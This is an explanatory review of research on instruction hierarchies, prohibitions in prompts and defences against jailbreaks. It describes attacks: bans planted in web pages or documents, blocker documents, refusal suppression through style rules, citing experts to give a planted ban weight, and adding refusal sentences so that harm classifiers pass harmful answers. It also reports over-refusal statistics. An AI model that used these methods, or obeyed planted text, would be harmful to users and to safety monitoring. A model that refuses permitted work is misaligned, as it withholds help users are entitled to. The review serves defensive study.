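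According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Developers can therefore impose almost any restriction. The 2025 edition of the Model Spec gives them "broad latitude" and relies on competition to penalize those who restrict their users too much. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) gives a mild example in which a system instruction bans content about real public figures and a user asks for a homework essay about Taylor Swift. The model should refuse even though the essay would harm nobody, because the hierarchy determines whose ban applies regardless of whether the ban is sensible.

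In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI promises users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" and says that customization should never override any principle above the guideline level. It encourages outside developers to follow these principles but requires them to do so only where its usage policies apply. A ban on discussing the risks of a medicine would break OpenAI's commitments in ChatGPT, but might be allowed in another company's app. Mowshowitz reports that this part of the document did not change in 2026.

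Some prohibitions apply even though nobody has stated them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use judgment in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". The current edition, as Cornelißen quotes it, says that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", a rule about remembered information. For example, if a user once told the model that she was pregnant, the model must not reveal this when it drafts an email to her colleagues. This may be hard to do, since a model can hint at a secret word in a story without ever writing it.

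Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI's document relies on principles and rules of action, and that the 2026 update probably widened the contrast. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that its models should follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. A chain of command settles disputes over who may forbid what more predictably than good character does, though good character might help more with a ban that nobody foresaw.

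In the current edition, OpenAI still says that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Conflicting constraints in older models

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, a study presented at the AI conference AAAI, tested whether a system message really outranks a user's. They took 100 ordinary writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and added two constraints that no reply could satisfy together. The six pairs were:

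- English or French
- capital or lowercase letters
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
- at least 10 sentences or fewer than 5
- including two given words or avoiding them
- using the word "like" at least five times or less than twice

The researchers put one constraint in the system message and the other in the user's message, along with the task. They used each pair in both arrangements, which made 1,200 prompts. They also wrote a longer, more realistic version of each prompt.

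The main measure, primary obedience, is the share of replies that satisfy only the system message's constraint. The table shows the results for the short prompts. The last column shows the results when the system message also included an instruction to always follow the constraint.

| Model | One constraint, no conflict | Primary obedience | With emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
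| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

All six models could follow each constraint on its own, so the failures come mostly from the conflict between constraints. The longer prompts changed individual figures but not the overall pattern. Average primary obedience across all setups ranged from 9.6% for Qwen to 45.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

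Some replies satisfy neither constraint, for example by mixing English and French. To leave these out, Geng and colleagues also calculate priority adherence:

PAR = R1 / (R1 + R2)

R1 is primary obedience, and R2 is the share of replies that satisfy only the user's constraint. If 20% of replies obey only the system message, 60% obey only the user and 20% obey neither, primary obedience is 20% and priority adherence is 25%.

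Each constraint appears equally often in the system message and the user's message, so a model that chose between constraints regardless of their source would score about 50% on priority adherence. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23.6% and Qwen 14.4%. Placement therefore did affect Claude and Qwen, but they followed the lower-ranked user's message more often than the system message. This may be simply because the user's constraint came later and stood next to the task.

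The models rarely mentioned the contradiction. Llama 70B mentioned it most often, in 20.3% of replies, but even in those replies it followed the user more often than the system message. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12.0% of replies and almost never followed the user in them, but about half of those replies satisfied neither constraint. Geng and colleagues think OpenAI's hierarchy training explains why GPT-4o so rarely followed the user in these cases.

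### Do models care more about the rule than its source?

Geng and colleagues also argue that models prefer some kinds of constraint, whoever imposes them. They measured this by putting both constraints into the user's message, with no ranking, and calculating constraint bias:

CB = (R_c1 − R_c2) / (R_c1 + R_c2)

R_c1 and R_c2 are the shares of replies that satisfy each constraint. A score of zero means no preference, and 1 or −1 means the model always follows the same constraint. For example, a model that avoids the given words in 80% of replies and includes them in 10% has a bias of 0.78 towards avoiding them.

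Scores often exceeded 0.5 in one direction or the other. All six models tended to use lowercase rather than capitals, write more sentences rather than fewer, and avoid words rather than include them. They differed on length, with Qwen tending strongly towards short answers and Llama 8B towards long ones.

The shared preference for avoiding words gives prohibitions an advantage. A ban planted by an attacker could override a legitimate instruction to mention something, even if the attacker's text ranks lower. The same bias would help a developer whose ban conflicts with a user's request. However, the test used only one pair of keywords, and "awesome" is easy to leave out of most texts. A ban on a word that is hard to avoid might not have this advantage.

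Geng and colleagues propose that models have learned human hierarchies better than artificial ones. They put both constraints in one message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern, one to a paper in *Nature* and the other to a personal blog, or one to a majority of experts and the other to a minority. GPT-4o-mini followed the more authoritative source in 70.0% to 77.8% of the replies that satisfied exactly one constraint, compared with 47.5% for the system message.

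The comparison exaggerates the effect for the weaker models. Qwen's score rose from 14.4% with system messages to 54.0% with the CEO, which is barely better than chance. Most of the increase could come from no longer placing the favoured constraint in a separate, earlier message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.4% on the same test, so it sided with the intern about twice as often as with the CEO. Expert consensus had a clearer effect, with scores of 62.0% to 77.8% for the three models tested. An attacker might therefore do better to attribute a planted ban to 90% of experts than to an executive.

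All six models are now old, and the study covers single exchanges with formatting rules. It doesn't show how the models would treat a safety rule that conflicts with a user's request.

### Training models to follow the ranking

Newer training methods deliberately create conflicts between instructions and reward the model for resolving them correctly. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. The model being trained was rewarded for following the system prompt when given a rewritten prompt and the user otherwise, so it had to work out whether there was a conflict before it answered.

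Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker that kept adapting:

1. A language model writes a task with a high-priority instruction, along with a short program that checks whether a reply obeys it.
2. An attacking model writes a lower-priority message designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, tries it out and revises it.
3. GPT-5-Mini answers the final message several times, and the program scores each answer.
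4. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Many of the instructions are ordinary bans on things like swearing, using emoji, naming competitors or revealing a PIN. The researchers kept the tasks easy so that a failure would nearly always mean the model had followed the wrong instruction. A program judges the responses, so the model can't earn a reward just by persuading a judge model.

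The table shows how often the model did the right thing before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 hierarchy tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI's own test | 44% | 100% |
| Prompt injection, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |

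The perfect score was measured on a fixed set of attacks. People who could adapt their attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks after the training, down from 36.2% before it, and needed more attempts. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack the improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacking model's success rate kept climbing.

A model can also learn to follow the hierarchy in a useless way, for instance by refusing whenever a password comes up. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. Leaving these requests out raised the average hierarchy score slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who compared the two models only on resistance to attacks would choose the one trained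 without these requests, even though it is less helpful and refuses more harmless requests.

Even with those examples, the training reduced how often a judge preferred GPT-5-Mini's answer to one from OpenAI's older o1 model, from 71% to 66% of ordinary conversations. A measure of how well its style suits users also fell, from 46% to 40%.

These results partly answer the objection that models follow certain constraints whatever their source. GPT-5-Mini already followed the system message in conflicts far more often than the models in the AAAI study, although the tests differ. The training also directly discourages a general preference for bans. Some tasks require the reply to include a word, such as "kiwi", and a model that always obeyed bans would lose its reward whenever the attacker forbade that word. The improvement carried over to conversations quite unlike the training tasks.

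But Guo and colleagues report scores by test and not by type of constraint, so the trained model could have a high average and still favor bans. Testing it on the AAAI study's pairs of constraints, both ways round, would show whether it does. The model also did not improve when system and developer messages conflicted, which suggests that it may have learned to give less weight to instructions from users and tools more than to apply a ranking in general.

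The problem also affects models with hierarchy training. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that a model can still give a lower-priority user request too much weight internally, so that an unsafe request overrides the system's constraint.

### Bans planted in documents

An instruction hierarchy works best against attacks in which a third party plants a ban in a document. Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare three kettles, and one product page includes the instruction "do not mention other brands". The user's request outranks the page and requires naming the other brands, so the model should ignore the ban. The same reasoning applies to a blocker document that instructs the model to disregard other sources and decline to answer.

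A trivial ban is harder to deal with, because the model can obey "do not use semicolons" and still compare the kettles. Guo and colleagues rank tool results lowest, but under their formula the model honours any instruction that is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. The five-level scheme has the same rule. Read literally, both would let a stranger's web page impose a ban that could make the whole answer thinner. Guo and colleagues call tool results untrusted, so they presumably don't want this. The Model Spec avoids the problem by giving tool results no authority, so the model should ignore the ban on semicolons even though nothing conflicts with it.

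This protection depends on the software labelling text correctly. The 2025 edition treats any unquoted plain text in a user's message as a possible instruction from the user. If a reviewer pastes a manuscript into a chat window, its hidden text may therefore carry the reviewer's authority, unless the model identifies that text as part of the paper. The problem would be worse if an application copied a user's profile into the system prompt.

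A user can also delegate authority by accident. Under the Spec, a higher-ranked instruction can give authority to text that would otherwise have none, so a user who writes "follow the style guide on this page" could oblige the model to obey a ban that an attacker planted there.

None of these rules cover a document that gives no orders. For example, an attacker can plant a page about an invented court order, and the model will apply its own privacy rules to that false fact. The 2025 edition says models should not let lower-ranked text change how they interpret higher-ranked principles, but here the model may interpret the principles correctly and still be wrong about the fact. If the false fact makes two root-level principles appear to conflict, that edition says the model should default to inaction, which is what the attacker wants.

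### Style rules that leave no room for refusal

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* describes jailbreaks as attempts by a lower-ranked user to override a system instruction to be safe. That description fits a prompt that tells the model to ignore its rules, but it fits refusal suppression less well, because users are entitled to ask for short answers without apologies.

A bakery's chatbot might be told to keep one ingredient secret. A customer tells it to answer in exactly three words, never to apologise and never to say "can't", and then asks for the ingredient. The request conflicts with the bakery's rule, but the style rules don't, since "That stays secret" satisfies all the rules. Under the hierarchy, the model should therefore obey the customer's style rules and still decline. But the hierarchy doesn't help the model find a reply that does both, and a model that has only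 a few ways of refusing may reveal the ingredient instead.

In theory, a strict answer format is easier to deal with. If the customer asks whether the ingredient is honey and allows only "yes" or "no", any truthful answer reveals something about the ingredient. No acceptable reply fits the format, so the model may ignore the format and decline in its own words. But the model has to detect this conflict before it chooses an answer, and in Llama-3.1-8B a letter-only instruction suppressed refusal whichever message contained it.

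Guo and colleagues wrote the safety policy into the system prompt, so that a harmful request openly conflicts with an instruction ranked higher in the hierarchy. With such a policy in place, their training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% without making the model noticeably less helpful. They did not test the policy against refusal suppression, so it is unclear how much of this protection would remain if the user also banned the usual refusals.

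Hiding a harmful question among harmless ones causes a different problem. Under the ranking, the model should clearly decline only the harmful question, but in a large batch the signal of harm fades before the model starts to answer.

### Permitted bans that misfire

A hierarchy of instructions does not help when the instructions don't conflict. Suppose a quiz app's developer describes the assistant as "from Lisbon" and forbids the word "beach", and a user asks it to name the capital of Portugal in one word. The developer and the user are both entitled to give these instructions, and "Lisbon" satisfies both. A model with the weakness behind the California Attack might still suppress "Lisbon" and answer "Porto". Ranking the instructions differently would not fix this, because the model has already accepted the right ones.

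A model can also break a legitimate ban. In an example conversation from Guo and colleagues, the system message forbids the word "pixel" and the user asks for a definition of it. The reply first defines a "picture element" as the smallest controllable unit of an image, but a few lines later it uses the phrase "pixels per inch" to describe how manufacturers measure screen density. The model was evidently applying the ban at first, since it had substituted another term for the word. It probably broke the ban later because "pixels per inch" is a stock phrase, so the semantic pressure to write "pixels" was high.

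## Making constraint-following hard to manipulate

A developer can reword a ban or train the model differently before it answers, or check the answer afterwards with separate software. Each measure works against only some attacks. For example, a filter for harmful content will let through a wrong answer to a geography question.

### Rewording the ban

*Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts collected from software code, found negative instructions in about 31% of prompts, but these made up only 7% of all instructions. Because prohibitions are usually a small part of a prompt, a developer could probably rewrite most of them by hand.

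Rana suggests avoiding a forbidden word such as "Paris" in the instruction by banning the whole category (no cities), giving a positive goal (use general geographic terms) or describing the word indirectly. Rana did not test these wordings and expects them to help only with priming. In 40% of failures, the ban clearly lowered the word's probability, but not enough to prevent its use. A category ban also forbids more than necessary, since an assistant that can't name any city can't tell a customer where the nearest branch is. In the Taboo experiments, naming the forbidden words helped far more than it hurt.

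In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly compared positive and negative wordings, though for word counts rather than forbidden words. They gave 13 models 100 short tasks with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The table shows how often answers had exactly the required length, averaged over the 11 models in their main analysis.

| Wording | Right length |
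|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |

The double negative in the last row worked as well as the positive wording, so negation can't be the whole problem. In a follow-up with nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end scored 36.7%, compared with 54.9% for the original positive wording and 33.8% for the worst wording in the table. Much of the original wording's advantage may come from stating the target early in a short sentence.

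These results don't apply directly to word bans. "Exactly eight words" and "no more or fewer than eight words" allow the same answers, but "do not say Paris" has no positive equivalent. Replacing it with "use general geographic terms" changes the task, so a developer who does this has to check that the new task is still the one they want.

Two less direct studies also support telling a model what to do rather than what not to do. In code generation, *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that "use X" appeared easier to follow than "do not use Y". Models obeyed over 99% of rules that matched their coding habits, and compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against them. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) asked models to simulate people and checked whether a persona changed answers it should not have affected. An instruction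 that defined where the persona applied and gave a default for everything else prevented this more often than a bare prohibition. But in one forced-choice task, that instruction worked in only 3 of the 5 cases where the persona had a clear effect.

Adding an alternative to a ban therefore seems sensible and takes almost no effort, but it is a limited defence. Rewording can't help when the attacker writes the ban, and removing an unnecessary ban would stop the California Attack only if the ban contributes to the error, which nobody has established.

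### Training models to obey bans

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, trained models to avoid whatever topic the system prompt names. In their example, a chatbot for British students must not discuss American universities and should talk about British ones instead. They created the training data in three steps:

1. A language model writes a conversation in which the chatbot ends up mentioning the forbidden topic.
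2. The same model criticises the chatbot's last reply and rewrites it without the topic.
3. Training makes the rewritten reply more likely than the original one.

This produced about 162,000 conversations. The table shows how often each model mentioned the topic in test conversations, which used topic pairs that did not appear in training.

| Model | No ban | With ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
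| The same, after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| The same, after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, banning a topic had no useful effect on the OpenHermes models. After training, the ban roughly halved mentions of the topic, and the models behaved as before when there was no ban. Conversation quality changed little on a ten-point test, with the 7B model rising from 5.19 to 5.28 and the 13B model falling from 6.28 to 6.09. The system prompt always named an alternative topic too, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would obey a ban given without one.

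More recent work on robots found a similar benefit from training. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) tested three robot-control models that had learned only from positive commands. The models succeeded on 1% to 15% of negated commands, and on 69% to 89% after training on demonstrations of such commands. Rewriting each negated command as a positive one succeeded 55.7% of the time, compared with 88.5% for a training method that needed no new demonstrations. Rewriting may be a poor substitute for training when the system has to act on the rewritten command.

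This kind of training addresses cases where a model breaks a ban, including those caused by priming. It could make other attacks worse, since a model that obeys bans more reliably may also obey an attacker's bans. Developers would need to combine it with training on whose instructions to follow.

### Refusing after the first few words

Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that ordinary safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. To fix this, they trained on examples that start with a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, then switch to a refusal. This teaches the model that it can still refuse after starting a harmful answer.

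Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, extended this idea to the model's internal state. While training the model to refuse, they removed the refusal direction at random:

h′ = h − Q × M × (h · r̂) r̂

Two random switches can be added to Arditi and colleagues' formula for removing the direction r̂ from an internal state h: Q for the layer and M for the position within it. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.5, the formula removes the direction about a quarter of the time, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on it.

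The table compares versions of Llama-3 8B. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates. In the first attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of a harmful answer. The last column is the share of 200 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Training | Opening supplied | Human-written jailbreaks | Requests disguised as code | Harmless requests refused |
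|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.8% | 7.0% | 87.1% | not reported |
| Ordinary refusal training | 82.7% | 3.0% | 58.8% | 39.5% |
| Qi and colleagues' method | 3.0% | 4.5% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| Xie and colleagues' method | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 29.0% |

Training on bad starts almost eliminated the first attack and halved over-refusal compared with ordinary refusal training. Also removing the refusal direction blocked the code attack, but the model then refused more harmless requests. The method was less effective on Mistral 7B, where the code attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time.

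Xie and colleagues don't report separate results for refusal suppression, but there is reason to expect their training to give some protection against it. A list of bans can lead a model to begin a harmful answer, and the training teaches it to stop. Ball and colleagues also found that successful jailbreaks usually weaken the refusal signal, and the training simulates this weakening. But an attacker's bans apply to the whole answer, so they might also make it harder for the model to stop later.

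The method also lowered Llama-3's score for conversation quality from 6.89 to 5.94 and its accuracy on school maths problems from 75.4% to 72.4%. Over-refusal rose as training removed the direction more often, from 22.0% at p = 0.1 to 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% at p = 1. The training data included 500 examples from the two collections that supplied the harmless test requests, so over-refusal could be higher on other kinds of request.

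### Refusing without stock phrases

If a model always declines in the same few words, an attacker knows which words to ban. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on safety examples that explain what is wrong with a request but leave out the usual "I'm sorry, but I cannot". They wanted to reduce over-refusal, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 65% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 40% when the training examples also included the stock phrase.

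Safety changed little. On one set of harmful requests, both versions complied 2% of the time. On another, the version without stock phrases complied 6% of the time and the other version 2%. Across four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, the averages were 20% and 21%.

A fixed opening seems to cause some of the over-refusal even when it isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim started every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 45% of the harmless requests. They think a repeated template teaches the model to react to superficial features of a request, such as the word "shoot" in a question about photography.

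Kim and Kim didn't test prompts that ban the usual refusal phrases. A model that has learned to decline by explaining would not need those phrases, which should help. But the original refusal suppression rules also forbid disclaimers and negative remarks about the subject, so explaining why something is dangerous would break them. The defence might therefore work against a short list of forbidden phrases but fail against the full set of rules.

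### Training on pairs of prompts

Another approach teaches a model to treat a disguised request as it would treat the plain one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model. One stays fixed and sees the plain harmful request, which it normally refuses. The other sees the same request inside a jailbreak and writes an answer. For each token y_t of that answer, training compares

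δ_t = log p_trained(y_t | jailbreak) − log p_fixed(y_t | plain request)

Both probabilities also depend on the tokens already written. Suppose the trained copy gives "Sure" a 60% probability as its first word, and the fixed copy gives it 1%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 4.1, so training makes "Sure" less likely after the jailbreak. Because the trained copy generates its own answers, training corrects mistakes it actually makes.

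Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. They also trained a separate attacking model against each model. The defended models resisted nearly 99% of attacks. An older version of the method, which trains on prewritten answers, did worse, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. The researchers write in the abstract that the older version resisted 87% of attacks, but in the introduction that the attacker broke 87% of the test behaviours. The older version also lowered one model's maths test score by 28 percentage points, a loss the new method largely avoided.

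The same training reduced how often models adopted a wrong answer the user had suggested, from 15.4% to 8.1%. Similar training on pairs of prompts with and without an innocent mention of the right answer might work against the California Attack, but nobody has tried it.

Bans need more care than ordinary jailbreaks because a model shouldn't simply ignore them. A ban on commas should change how the model writes a soup recipe, but it shouldn't affect whether the model refuses a harmful request. Training only on harmful requests with bans could teach the model to refuse whenever a prompt contains a list of rules, much as Chen and colleagues' first attempt at training made a model refuse harmless multiple-choice questions. The training data therefore also needs harmless requests with the same bans.

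A developer can also train the attacker and the defender together. *GPT-Red* (2026) scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful possible one, and trains the attacker to raise that score and the defender to lower it. It discards attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a change of form, and attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation. These filters make sense, but they might remove some attacks that rely on constraints, because a forced-choice question supplies its own harmful options and a long list of odd bans doesn't resemble normal conversation. A developer worried about such attacks should check that enough of them pass the filters.

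### Reasoning before answering

A model that reasons before answering can check a draft against its rules, which helped gpt-oss-20b in the Taboo experiments. Reasoning can also help a model notice harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful requests whose parts were scattered through a text. The share of safe answers from gpt-oss-120b rose from 27.0% with low reasoning effort to 64.6% with medium and 80.4% with high. The step from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning but brought a smaller gain in safety than the step from low to medium.

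Safety training designed for reasoning models had a much larger downside. Fu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with two versions trained using the SafePATH and STAR-1 methods.

| Model | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on scattered requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

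The original model's low refusal rate isn't a realistic target, because that model also gave unsafe answers to 28% of plain harmful requests. Still, both safer versions refused over a third of harmless requests. STAR-1 refused them at nearly the same rate as SafePATH but protected much less against the scattered requests.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains a model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts reasoning. The researchers report a better balance between safety and over-refusal than two earlier methods, but acknowledge that their models still refuse a non-trivial share of harmless requests in some settings. Deciding early could help if an attacker's rules would otherwise steer the reasoning, but it could miss harm that becomes clear only after the model has worked out what the request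 means.

### How over-refusal affects users

The harmless requests in these tests are written to resemble harmful ones, so the percentages overstate how often an ordinary user would meet a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that safety training made two models resist over 90% of harmful requests but refuse over 20% of harmless ones that looked toxic. A smaller model also refused completely normal requests, with a probability that reached about 10% during the early and middle stages of training.

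Some legitimate users regularly write requests that look harmful. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. Three models refused 12.2% of them overall, and the one designed with most emphasis on safety refused 19.5%. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

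Over-refusal also helps attackers who plant blocker documents, so a developer who measures only resistance to harmful requests could improve that resistance while making blocker-document attacks easier.

### Checking the answer outside the model

Software can enforce a ban on a word by setting the logits of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. In *Don't Say It!*, Gemma 3 4B followed the Taboo rules on 98.5% of cards with this blocking and 91.2% with only an instruction. gpt-oss-20b with reasoning did slightly worse with blocking (92.3%) than with the instruction (97.4%), mostly because it gave away the target word, which the software didn't block.

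Blocking tokens in advance can also remove permitted words that share a stem with a forbidden one. A second version lets the model finish each word, then goes back if the word is forbidden. When Gemma wrote descriptions with this version, a guessing model had the target among its ten most likely words for 17.0% of cards, compared with 11.3% when Gemma was instructed to avoid the forbidden words. If software enforces the ban, the prompt may not need to contain one, so an attacker would have no ban to misdirect.

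Harmful content is hard to detect by keyword because it has no fixed vocabulary. Some monitors instead check for refusal phrases and treat any answer without them as compliance. This fails when a prompt bans those phrases, because the monitor can't distinguish a refusal such as "That stays secret" from a harmful answer. A classifier that judges the answer's meaning should do better, but it also needs the question as input, since an answer of "B" can't be interpreted without the options.

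Even classifiers trained to judge harm can rely on refusal wording. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in the training data of WildGuard, a widely used classifier, were labelled harmless. A classifier trained on this data can learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign that an answer is harmless, whatever else the answer contains.

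Feng and colleagues added a sentence of refusal to harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. At least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's classification from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of the answers. Three neutral sentences, including one about the capital of France, did so for only 0.7%, so the extra text alone was not responsible. Two other classifiers, trained on more varied safe answers, which also explained risks or offered alternatives, changed their classifications for about 5%, close to their rates with neutral sentences.

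Feng and colleagues then found and weakened the internal components behind this shortcut. Across seven classifiers, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little effect on normal accuracy. The fix requires access to the classifier's internals but no retraining.

The classifiers also make mistakes without any manipulation. The five for which Feng and colleagues give detailed results caught 65% to 76% of the harmful answers in one test. The study also reports their F1 scores, which combine this catch rate (recall) with the share of flagged answers that really are harmful (precision):

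F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision works out to 77% to 87%, so 13% to 23% of the flagged answers were harmless. That share would be higher in a real product, where harmful answers are much rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 70% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 answers are harmful, it catches 70 of them and flags 1,998 harmless answers, so about 97% of its flags are wrong. A company could send flagged answers to a slower, more accurate check instead of blocking them all.

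A harm classifier addresses refusal suppression, forced choices and harmful questions hidden in a batch, because it doesn't depend on why the model failed to refuse. It can't detect a wrong but harmless answer, or one that a trivial ban has made too short. Catching those failures requires checking the answer for accuracy or completeness, and writing in two passes may help with completeness.

### A test that separates the causes

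A developer needs to know why a prompt fails before choosing a defence. The prompt comparison that would clarify the California Attack can also show whether extra text merely distracts a model, if the tester adds a few controls.

Suppose the question is "Which planet is the largest?" and the system prompt forbids the irrelevant word "ladder". The innocent mention describes the model as an assistant at the "Jupiter Café". A tester could proceed as follows:

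1. Check that the model reliably answers "Jupiter" to the plain question.
2. Forbid "Jupiter" itself, to confirm that the model can suppress the answer in this format.
3. Add the irrelevant ban and the café's name, first separately and then together.
4. Replace the café's name with "Maple Café", which keeps the ban and the length but doesn't mention the answer.
5. Restore "Jupiter Café" and invert the ban, telling the model that it may say "ladder".
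6. Convert the probability of "Jupiter" into log-odds for each prompt and compare them.

The table gives invented results for three models, in natural log-odds.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ban on "ladder" | 1.8 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Jupiter Café, no ban | 1.7 | −0.4 | 3.5 |
| Maple Café and ban | −0.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Jupiter Café and permission | −0.4 | −0.5 | 3.4 |
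| Jupiter Café and ban (the attack) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The attack looks equally successful against all three models, cutting the probability of the right answer from 98% to 38%. Two subtractions reveal the difference:

- *Attack minus Maple Café* shows whether it matters that the mentioned word is the answer. The results are −0.1 for Model A, −4.2 for B and −4.1 for C.
- *Attack minus permission* shows whether it matters that the sentence about "ladder" is a prohibition. The results are −0.1 for A, 0.0 for B and −3.9 for C.

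Model A is distracted, since any extra text of this kind harms its answer just as much. Model B suppresses the answer because the prompt mentions it, with or without a ban, as in copy suppression. Only Model C shows misdirected suppression, which requires both the mention and the ban. Removing the ban on "ladder" would fix Model C but only partly help Model A, and it wouldn't help Model B.

If a model doesn't report probabilities, the tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times. With 100 answers per prompt, the standard error of Model C's second difference would be about 0.6, small enough to detect a difference of 3.9. But the tester learns little about other questions by repeating one, so the tester needs many questions and should calculate the uncertainty across them, as Rana did by resampling prompts rather than individual answers.

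Tests should also vary the wording of the instructions. In Zhan and colleagues' study, changing one positive instruction to an exclusion reversed the ranking of 24.1% of the model pairs the study could compare. A developer who tests only one wording could choose the wrong model, so it makes sense to report the worst result as well as the average.

To study refusal suppression, the tester can add irrelevant bans, which a normal refusal already satisfies, to Wei and colleagues' comparison of bans and permissions. If the irrelevant bans lower the refusal rate as much as bans on refusing do, the drop is more likely due to extra instructions of any kind. Also running every version on harmless requests shows whether a defence has made the model safer or has only trained it to refuse prompts that contain rules.
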